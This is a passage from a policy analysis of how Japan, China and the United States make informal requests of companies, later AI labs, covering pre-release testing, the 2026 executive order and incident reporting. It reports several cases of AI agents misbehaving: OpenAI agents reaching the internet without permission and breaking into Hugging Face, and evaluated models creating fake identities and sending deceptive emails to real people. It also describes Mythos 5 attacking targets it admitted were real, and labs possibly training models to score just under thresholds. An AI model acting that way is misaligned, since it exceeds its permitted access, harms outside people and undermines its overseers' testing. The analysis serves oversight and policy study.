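The Act also exempts guidance in criminal investigations, schools, prisons and immigration matters, and some guidance that authorized officers give on the spot to protect public safety or health. Requests to other public bodies are exempt too, so Prime Minister Abe's 2020 request to school boards raised no issue under these rules.

### The GATT semiconductor panel, 1988

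Foreign governments found another way to challenge Japanese guidance. In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to try to prevent its chip makers from selling abroad below cost. MITI monitored each company's costs and export prices and asked the companies not to export below cost, though they had no legal duty to comply.

The European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor to the World Trade Organization. GATT prohibited most export restrictions other than duties and taxes. Japan replied that its requests were not restrictions, because companies could ignore them.

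The panel that heard the complaint disagreed in its 1988 report, *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors*. The treaty prohibited restrictive "measures", a broader term than laws or regulations. The panel asked whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that companies had sufficient incentives to follow the requests or disincentives to ignore them, and whether the restriction essentially depended on government action. If both were true, a request differed from an order only in form. The panel found that MITI's requests and monitoring met both conditions.

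This test is easier to satisfy than the one the Japanese Supreme Court adopted in 2005, because it does not require a nearly certain penalty. The condition about government action also excludes cases in which companies would have behaved the same way without the ministry. It would be hard to decide whether the 1965 steel cartel was such a case, because the producers designed it but wanted MITI to enforce it.

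The two tests serve different purposes, so a request could be a government measure under GATT without being a disposition in a Tokyo court. Only governments could bring a GATT complaint, and a successful one put pressure on Japan to change its policy but did not compensate any chip maker. The panel's reasoning is still useful for judging informal requests elsewhere, because both tests depend on how the request works in practice, not on what officials call it.

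### Whether the rules changed practice

The challengers in these cases were all developers or hospital founders who wanted an approval from a local government and had already lost time or money. A large manufacturer that depends on its ministry has much more to lose by suing. In the kind of guidance Nakagawa considered most typical, officials ask firms to follow the officials' own policy. When he wrote in 1998, the courts had not yet issued a substantial ruling on such guidance from national ministries to industry.

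Japanese people also seldom sue the government. Kadomatsu's figures show no more than about 3,500 new administrative suits in any year from the late 1940s to the mid-2000s. The number rose gradually after 1990, but he doubts that the 2004 reform sped up the increase much.

Some officials continued to use permits to enforce their recommendations. *Taking "Regulatory Courts" Seriously* (Kadomatsu 2017) describes a quarrying business that wanted to use part of the coast for a pier to ship rock. Although the pier would apparently have harmed neither the environment nor traffic, the prefecture's governor repeatedly recommended a remote site where building would have been difficult, and finally refused permission. The Supreme Court found the refusal unlawful in 2007, but the business still had to take its case to the highest court more than twenty years after Shinagawa.

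Kaneko's *Axiology of Administrative Discretion (gyōsei sairyō) as Well as Administrative Guidance* (2020) offers some evidence that judges have recognized "forced consent" behind guidance more often in recent years. Nakagawa's later judgement that officials use guidance much as they did before the Act is compatible with this finding, because it concerns the ministries rather than the courts. Neither finding measures how often officials apply improper pressure.

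The shortage of lawsuits is weak evidence that the rules failed, because they can also work without one. A company's lawyer can mention Article 32 in a meeting, and an official who is asked to put a hint in writing may drop it, without anyone outside the room knowing. But asking for a written statement also signals that the company is preparing for a dispute, so a company that values the relationship may prefer not to ask.

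The rules would probably have helped Sumitomo more than Lions Petroleum. MITI threatened Sumitomo in public, so the company could easily have shown that a cut in its coal would be retaliation. Taiji Sato of Lions could have argued that MITI's alleged request to his bank was unfavourable treatment under Article 32, but he would have had to prove what officials said in a conversation he did not hear. The bank also had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

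## How Japan and China make requests of AI companies

Most of the firms in Japan's older disputes had factories, branches or building sites within officials' jurisdiction. The leading AI labs are American companies that sell to Japanese customers over the internet and need no Japanese licence to release a model. In 2025, Japan still chose guidance as its main way of dealing with them, although by the end of 2026 its government was preparing to add penalties. Chinese agencies also make informal requests, but they decide whether a chatbot may be released to the public.

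### What the AI Promotion Act allows

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. Its main purpose is to get Japanese companies and public bodies to develop and use more AI.

Article 16 empowers the government to investigate and give guidance. In the English text from Japanese Law Translation, the government is to collect information on AI trends in Japan and abroad. It is also to analyse cases in which someone infringed citizens' rights by developing or using AI for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods. Based on its findings, it is to give companies and research institutes guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures".

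Under Article 7 of the Act, companies that build or use AI in their business "must cooperate" with government measures, whereas universities and ordinary citizens need only endeavour to. But the Act sets no penalty for companies that refuse, and officials can't order them to cooperate. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes Article 16 as a power to give administrative guidance and adds that the government may publish relevant information. Bad publicity therefore seems to be the only consequence of refusal that the Act itself provides.

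The Act is weakest before anything has gone wrong, which is when a government needs information if it wants to examine a dangerous model before release. In October 2026 a member of a government working group pointed out that Article 16 assumes an infringement has already occurred, and asked whether officials could demand a report when they only feared one. Another comment was that Japan's sectoral statutes mostly govern the use of AI, so no rules cover the development and testing of models. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a Japanese news report, quotes both points from the minutes.

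### How the government has used the Act

Under the Act, the government has issued non-binding guidelines on managing AI risks to the whole industry. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) advises companies that following them may reduce scrutiny of directors' duties after an AI incident. This gives directors a reason to comply regardless of any ministry's attitude, though it probably matters less to a foreign lab, whose directors answer to shareholders under another country's law.

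In August 2026, Japan's government addressed training data through a non-binding code that asks companies to follow its principles or publicly explain why they will not (Adnkronos, *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data*, 2026). Companies that comply announce it on their websites and notify the government. The code also covers overseas companies that serve Japan (The Japan Times, *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data*, 2026). Amber V's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026) reported that the public was sceptical because the code is not binding. This method can make a refusal public, which private guidance rarely does, but a company can also stay silent without penalty.

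Officials have also made inquiries to particular companies, with mixed results. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), the working group's draft report of 18 November 2026 acknowledged that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16. The power to investigate was then little more than a year old. The draft did not name the companies or say how many others had cooperated.

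### Requests to OpenAI and X

In June 2023, before the Act existed, Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published a caution to OpenAI about ChatGPT. It asked the company not to collect sensitive personal data, such as medical histories, without consent, and to remove any that still got into its training data. It also asked OpenAI to tell users in Japanese how the company would use their data. The privacy law let the commission issue guidance and, if that failed, recommendations and orders. The commission said it might take further action.

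OpenAI had reason to cooperate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the prime minister in April and talked of opening a Tokyo office, which the company did a year later. But neither side appears to have published an account of what OpenAI changed in its training data, and outsiders had no way to check. Italy's privacy regulator got a clearer result that spring with a binding order. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later with new privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. In April 2026 Japan's government submitted a bill to strengthen enforcement of its own privacy law by fining businesses that repeatedly commit serious violations, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026).

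The next request to OpenAI concerned Sora 2, a video model it released on 30 September 2025. Users quickly made clips of well-known anime characters, and in October the Cabinet Office asked the company to avoid anything that might infringe copyright. Copyright owners could sue, but officials had no power to make OpenAI change the product. The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, hoped the company would act voluntarily and suggested that the government might otherwise use the AI Promotion Act, which at that point would have meant officials giving more guidance.

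OpenAI changed its policy, but probably not because of the Japanese request. Altman announced on 3 October, before the request became public, that rights holders would get more control over the use of their characters. American film studios were complaining as well. The change applied to what users could generate and did not settle the dispute over training. Later that month, a trade group for Japanese publishers and studios asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission.

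In January 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office asked X Corp to immediately improve Grok, the chatbot of its parent company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualized images of others without their consent. Officials also sent written questions about how X prevented such violations, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). On 16 January the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said the company had not responded and the government would consider all options, including legal measures, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). The AI Promotion Act contained no such measures, so she would have needed another statute to take legal action.

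On the same day, X contacted the responsible department in the Philippines to propose corrective measures while the government was weighing a block on Grok, according to *Firm behind chatbot Grok reaches out to DICT amid possible ban* (Cabato, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia had already restricted access. A block in Japan, one of X's largest markets, would have hurt the company far more, but X had little reason to expect one.

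However, a day without a reply does not amount to a refusal, and X may have dealt with the most urgent threat first. That same week, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Japan got at least part of what it wanted, but Canada, California, the European Union and France were also investigating, and their pressure would probably have been enough on its own.

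### LY Corporation and its Korean shareholder

The communications ministry had much more influence over LY Corporation, the operator of Line, because LY is a Japanese company and the ministry regulates telecommunications. In 2023 intruders got into LY's systems through a contractor of Naver, which shared control of LY with SoftBank, and obtained several hundred thousand personal records. The intrusion was easier because LY and Naver shared an employee login system.

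The ministry's 2024 guidance extended to the governance of the whole group because LY was supposed to supervise a supplier that was also one of its ultimate owners. In May LY's president said the company had asked for a change in its capital structure, and SoftBank confirmed that it was discussing shares with Naver. The ministry could have ordered LY to improve its handling of private messages, but it apparently had no power to order a change of owners.

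A South Korean vice-minister expressed regret that Naver had felt pressured to sell and promised a firm response to any discrimination against Korean companies. When President Yoon Suk Yeol met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 26 May, Yoon said he understood that the guidance did not require Naver to sell, and Kishida described it as a request to review security governance.

On 1 July LY told the ministry that its owners considered it difficult to transfer shares in the short term. LY promised instead to separate its systems from Naver's and end most of its outsourcing to Naver, and the ministry accepted this. The guidance therefore led to expensive security changes but no change of ownership. Because the ministry had not ordered a sale, it could deny ever asking for one, which made it easier for both governments to back down. A request to an American lab could end the same way if Washington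 took the lab's side.

### Japan's plan to add penalties

In May 2026, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party raised the possibility of fines in a policy paper summarized by MLex (2026). *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published in July, still called for "responsible agile governance", but it also warned that AI agents might find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them without human direction. In October, the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told ministers to review the Act and strengthen the country's AI Safety Institute, according to Kantei.

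An advisory panel outlined a bill on 27 November that would cover companies offering powerful AI services to enough users in Japan. These companies would have to make their models refuse help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, prevent the models from breaking into other companies' servers, and report serious incidents. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) describes the state's authority under the existing law as weak and suggests that the drafters had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

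If the government found a company's measures inadequate, it would first recommend improvements. According to IT Home, citing Kyodo News, it could order them if the company ignored the recommendation, and could penalize the company only for disobeying the order. Officials would still begin with a request, but the company would know that an order and a penalty could follow. The working group's draft calls this penalty "indirect" because it would not punish a company simply for having poor safeguards. A company would, however, face a penalty for withholding a report that the government had demanded, and this would directly address the failed investigations under Article 16.

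The six companies that the working group heard from on 11 November differed in what they wanted. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months, because it considered voluntary efforts insufficient. Google warned against a rigid approach and duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that domestic firms would bear most of the burden if the government could not enforce the rules abroad. 日本時事新聞 found that the draft met several of these requests, for example by covering foreign services and protecting trade secrets.

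The penalties may be too small to change a large lab's behaviour. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine for disobeying an order at 100 million yen, about $628,000, with up to a year in prison for individuals. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The Japanese fine would be negligible for a lab with billions of dollars in revenue, though the lab might care about a public finding that it had defied a safety order. The draft bill also rejects regulation of AI development itself, so it would give officials no new leverage when asking labs to limit capabilities.

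### Regulatory talks in China

In a Chinese regulatory talk (*yuetan*), officials summon a company's managers, tell them what is wrong and ask them to correct it. The practice resembles Japanese guidance, but some talks have a stronger legal basis. China's Cybersecurity Law allows officials to summon the head of a network operator over a serious security risk and requires the operator to make the changes they ask for. Because the operator is legally required to comply, such a request would not count as administrative guidance in the Japanese sense.

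Chinese AI companies also need the regulator's consent to operate. Under rules from 2023, services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) notes that the Cyberspace Administration of China manages the registries. A company waiting for registration has little reason to test whether a request from the same agency is binding.

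The Cyberspace Administration and the police were already using talks before these rules existed. In March 2021 they had eleven companies summoned, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, over voice-chat apps and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound). Officials asked the companies to assess the security of these products, correct any problems and report to the authorities before adding features that could mobilize the public. Three weeks later another regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in an unrelated competition case, which showed every company at those meetings how heavily the state could punish.

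Other instructions never appear in an official notice. In February 2023 Nikkei Asia reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer the public access to ChatGPT and to consult officials before launching similar services. Tencent suspended several third-party programs on its WeChat app that claimed to provide ChatGPT. The informal instruction served as a stopgap until the government published its rules for generative AI that July.

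Such reports probably exaggerate how smoothly the system works. A Chinese company that bargains successfully with the Cyberspace Administration has good reason to keep quiet about it, and the agency publicizes the talks it wants others to notice. The sources are therefore much better evidence of what officials requested than of what they ultimately accepted.

### Leverage over foreign labs

China can't pressure the leading American labs the way it pressures domestic developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the Cyberspace Administration has no registration to refuse them and no local revenue to threaten. It can put pressure on foreign companies that do sell there, such as Nvidia. In July 2025 the agency summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In September the Financial Times reported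 that the agency had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The agency could thus hurt Nvidia through customers who needed official favour, much as MITI allegedly used Taiji Sato's bank to stop his gasoline imports.

American labs want Japanese customers, but Japan's government has few ready ways to stop the labs from selling to them. It could still buy its own AI services from a lab's competitors. According to the Cabinet Office, 180,000 government employees have access to its generative AI system, and the government wants to avoid depending too heavily on any one supplier. Japan's copyright law also gives companies unusually broad freedom to train models on other people's works, so a lab might make concessions to discourage the Diet from changing it.

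Both kinds of leverage are hard to use against one lab. A narrower copyright exception would also hurt Japanese developers, and dropping a leading model would leave officials with a worse tool. The government's stated ambition to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" gives labs another reason to doubt that it would retaliate. In the earlier inequality, R (the harm Japan could do to a foreign lab) is substantial, but the lab's estimate of p (the probability that Japan will do it) is probably low. Penalties would raise p for requests for incident reports and basic safeguards. Whether a lab agreed to delay a model it was training in the United States would still depend mostly on its goodwill, unless Washington made the same request.

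## Asking labs to submit models for testing before release

The United States can put far more pressure on the leading labs than Japan can, because the labs are American companies. Since 2023 it has asked them to let outsiders test new models before release, and by May 2026 five labs had signed agreements with a government testing centre to allow this. It is unclear how thorough the tests are, partly because the centre stopped publishing its results soon afterwards.

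### From general promises to signed agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more joined over the next year. They promised, among other things, to have both employees and outsiders test new systems before release. Each company could choose its own outside testers, and none promised to let the government test its systems.

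At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including some from China, South Korea and the Gulf, promised to publish frameworks describing the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The pledge covered limiting capabilities as well as testing, but each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

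Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 and asked leading labs for early access to their models for testing. Its American counterpart, a new unit of the Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept the agreements. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the two older partnerships continued under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. That autumn the government renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

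### What the agreements give the testers

CAISI may evaluate a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do research with the lab. Labs frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. Testers can work in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part.

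By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not yet been released. The total seems to include evaluations made after release, so it doesn't show how often labs submitted models beforehand. CAISI also hasn't published a list of the models that labs released without showing them to anyone first.

As NIST describes these agreements, a bad test result can't stop a release. Their stated purposes are to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and keep the government informed about what AI can do. After the executive order of June 2026, an administration official also said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

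But officials who learn of a dangerous capability from a test may have other powers to act on it. In June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. A lab deciding whether to ignore CAISI's findings would have to consider what the rest of the government might do with them.

### Why the president had to ask

By the spring of 2026, officials wanted earlier and more regular access to models. Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Britain's institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. The White House began considering a review system that would give the government first access to such models.

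Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the president probably had no power to make labs take part in testing. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 because courts would be unlikely to accept such stretched readings of either statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 was a better candidate, since President Biden had relied on it in 2023 for an order on model testing that Trump later rescinded. But Congress wrote the Act to make industry produce what the country needs for its defence in an emergency. Title I lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other work, and Title III lets him support the production of critical materials with loans and grants. Title VII comes closest, because it lets the government gather information from firms. Ball and Frazier read this as a power to take testimony and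 inspect books and premises, mainly to find weak points in supply chains, so it is a poor fit for requiring labs to hand over models for testing.

The analysis is persuasive about compelling a test, but its list omits export control law, which the government used against Anthropic a month later. Officials can't use that law to order a lab to submit a model, but they can use it to create difficulties for a lab that refuses.

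Ball and Frazier expected labs to volunteer two or three weeks of testing out of self-interest, because the press would blame a lab that skipped federal testing if cyberattacks followed. They imagined a company releasing a model with strong hacking abilities a few days before the November elections. Politicians could then allege that someone had used it to tamper with election systems. Testing would also give defenders some warning, even if the lab released the model on schedule. If CAISI found a serious threat, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, might be able to draw on an emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare.

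They also thought labs would accept a voluntary test to keep a mandatory one "off the table". This is less convincing, because they had just argued that a mandatory scheme would probably be unlawful. Labs have little to fear from a rule that courts would strike down, so the argument works only if labs expect Congress to legislate.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump nearly signed an order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. That draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, the lobbying firm BGR explains in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

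Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. They also had to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The government shares its assessments with labs "as appropriate", so a lab may not learn exactly how its model did.

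Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the labs. Under it, a lab can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the lab releases the model to those partners. Public release may come later still, though press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a lab could offer only three days.

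Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. An official can't cite section 3 as the authority for requiring a licence, but section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws, and Congress could still require one by statute.

Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, or treated a lab badly for declining to take part, the lab could sue only under some other law. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act gives firms more protection, because it forbids national officials to punish a firm for declining most kinds of guidance.

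The order contains no penalty for refusing, but refusing could still hurt a company. The law firm Skadden advised its clients that companies outside the framework might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions similarly said that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

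### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August the White House went through the finished version with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

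Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A covered model must also be state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. Various officials, rather than one agency, will review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit them as close to release as possible.

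During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the lab's own staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while officials examined it. The word could also mean government employees, since the June order requires protection against leaks by insiders. Only the first reading would keep a dangerous model out of use inside the lab.

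The White House has given no clear reason for keeping the framework private. The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, and an official told Axios only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There is a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark, because a lab that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. The harm in publishing how long a review lasts or who conducts it is less clear. In Japan, officials who make the same request of several firms must normally publish their common guidelines.

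Smaller labs objected that they could not read rules their larger competitors had helped to write. Companies that work with open models, whose weights anyone can download, did not know whether they could submit them. Some feared that being left out would hurt them more than a review, because customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Others saw an advantage for open developers, who would have fewer obligations while they tried to catch up. Companies without an invitation faced what Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* called "a complicated choice about whether to opt in", since they would have to decide before seeing the terms.

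Critics outside the industry disagreed about whether the framework was too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Both objections could be right, because a lab that values government contracts may feel unable to refuse a review, and outsiders cannot tell whether the review is demanding.

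By September, a coalition from the left and right was calling on the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). CBS News confirmed that the framework was still private on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

### The request to put American testers first

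On 9 September ITPro reported that Anthropic had not given its new model, Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

A likely explanation emerged two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The report relied on an unnamed person and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), but a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of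 the National Cyber Director. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

Anthropic appears to have complied. In announcing Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of American organizations had access and that it was working with the government to add domestic and foreign partners. Both Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the request, and OpenAI did not publicly accept or refuse it.

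The senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier practice of including the British institute, unless American testers had finished sooner. Anthropic also had a particular reason to agree in September, because three months earlier the government had shown that it could keep the company's models from foreign users.

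A sensible argument for the request is that officials will want to fix any government networks a model can break into before anyone else, even an ally, tests the model. But a delay of a few weeks may leave no time for testing before release, and a later test comes too late to change the decision to release. The British institute also has about eight times the budget of CAISI, which receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A request meant to improve American security could therefore leave a model less thoroughly tested.

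### Whether labs kept their testing promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

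These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero, while one that published a long account of mediocre testing could score well. The low average is strong evidence that outsiders could not verify many of the promises, but weaker evidence that companies broke them.

Labs were slow at first to give governments early access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024, five months after labs agreed to government testing at a summit, that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything like early access. By 2026 the practice had become much more common. The US government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google reported that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch, according to Forlini. Kelly described Anthropic's failure to submit one model to British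 testers as a break with usual practice.

The improvement fits the Japanese pattern, in which guidance worked best when officials dealt with a few firms whose compliance they could observe. Testing is also a small burden for a lab compared with a merger or a halt to training. But the labs supplied much of this evidence, and companies rarely disclose skipped tests. A better measure would be a list of major releases with the date testers received each model, but neither government seems to publish one.

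### How good the tests are

Testing can be superficial even when a lab provides the access it promised, partly because time is limited. Testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do so once, but if they fail within thirty days, a more patient attacker might still succeed. A thirty-day window is therefore better for finding a danger than for ruling one out. It may also be too short for the lab to fix what the testers find, unless the lab is willing to postpone the release.

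Choosing which version to test involves a similar compromise. If testers examine an early version, the lab has time to respond, but later training may change the model's abilities. The August framework favours nearly finished models, so the results should apply to the product that customers receive, but by then the lab may have used the model internally for months. In May, while evaluating an unreleased model, OpenAI's agents began to coordinate in ways that led to a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent that.

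Testers also need to know what a model can do without its safeguards, since an attacker may get around them or steal the weights. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Testers should also test the version with safeguards, because a lab may be able to release an otherwise dangerous model safely if its safeguards work. CAISI often receives models with safeguards reduced or removed, but its public description of the agreements does not guarantee this for every test.

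Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026 the British institute gave models internet access and switched off important safeguards during cybersecurity evaluations. Nolan reported that the institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. A testing centre therefore needs secure facilities and enough staff to watch the models, which is difficult on a small budget.

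The institute then published research on what had gone wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Similar problems appeared in other companies' models. Other researchers can examine these findings, and the lab's customers can ask what the lab has done about them.

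American testers have lost much of their freedom to publish. In June officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research, ABC News reported. Some findings should stay secret, such as instructions for an attack that still works. But CAISI would not help attackers by publishing how long it had a model, which version it tested and whether the lab fixed the problems.

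The benchmark may also miss important dangers because, under the June order, it measures only cyber capabilities. A model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold. CAISI's mandate also covers biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and it can still test for these under its separate agreements. But labs and officials may mistake a completed review for proof of safety, as Japan's nuclear regulator did when TEPCO finished accident plans that left out tsunamis.

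The centre's independence has weakened too. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. In October the White House planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Supporters of the change told the Associated Press it could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics feared officials would soften the centre's findings to please the industry. The White House wants American labs to stay ahead of China, so it has a reason to prefer quick, favourable reviews. Japan's nuclear safety agency had a similar conflict of interest before 2011.

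## Asking labs to report incidents and accept outside audits

A testing centre knows whether a lab has sent it a model, but a government that asks for incident reports can't see what a lab has left out. Japan's nuclear regulator learned of cracks that TEPCO had hidden only after a whistleblower wrote to it in 2000. In the summer of 2026, several labs disclosed that their agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other organizations' computer systems. The first labs to disclose this seem to have done so without any government asking. That autumn, six companies promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors, who might find problems that a lab had missed or concealed.

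### Why a lab might stay silent

A lab can gain from having its model tested before release, because a good result reassures customers. But an incident report may drive customers away, and it gives lawyers evidence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated a California computer fraud statute and that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

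The earlier inequality, C < p × R + G, shows why a request alone is weak here. C is now the lab's loss from reporting, and p is the probability that someone punishes it for silence, which can't be higher than the probability that someone finds out. Suppose the lab expects no goodwill from reporting and a one in ten chance of discovery, with punishment certain if it is discovered. The punishment would then have to be more than ten times the loss from reporting to make the lab report.

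The chance that outsiders discover an incident depends heavily on the kind of incident. A victim who notices a break-in can announce it, so the lab gains little by hiding its part. But many victims notice nothing, and some of the most informative incidents have no outside victim. If a model escapes its restrictions and the lab stops it before it reaches anyone else, only the lab's staff will know.

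### When OpenAI knew and whom it told

In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was training as a research experiment got onto the internet without permission. One of the company's teams noticed signs of this late that month, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents caused an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know how significant the other team's findings were. The company fixed the faults it had found and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 12 July the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

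Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day its investigators linked the agents to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its role to Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, about a day after it understood what had happened. The much longer delay was between the first sightings in late May and the alarm in July.

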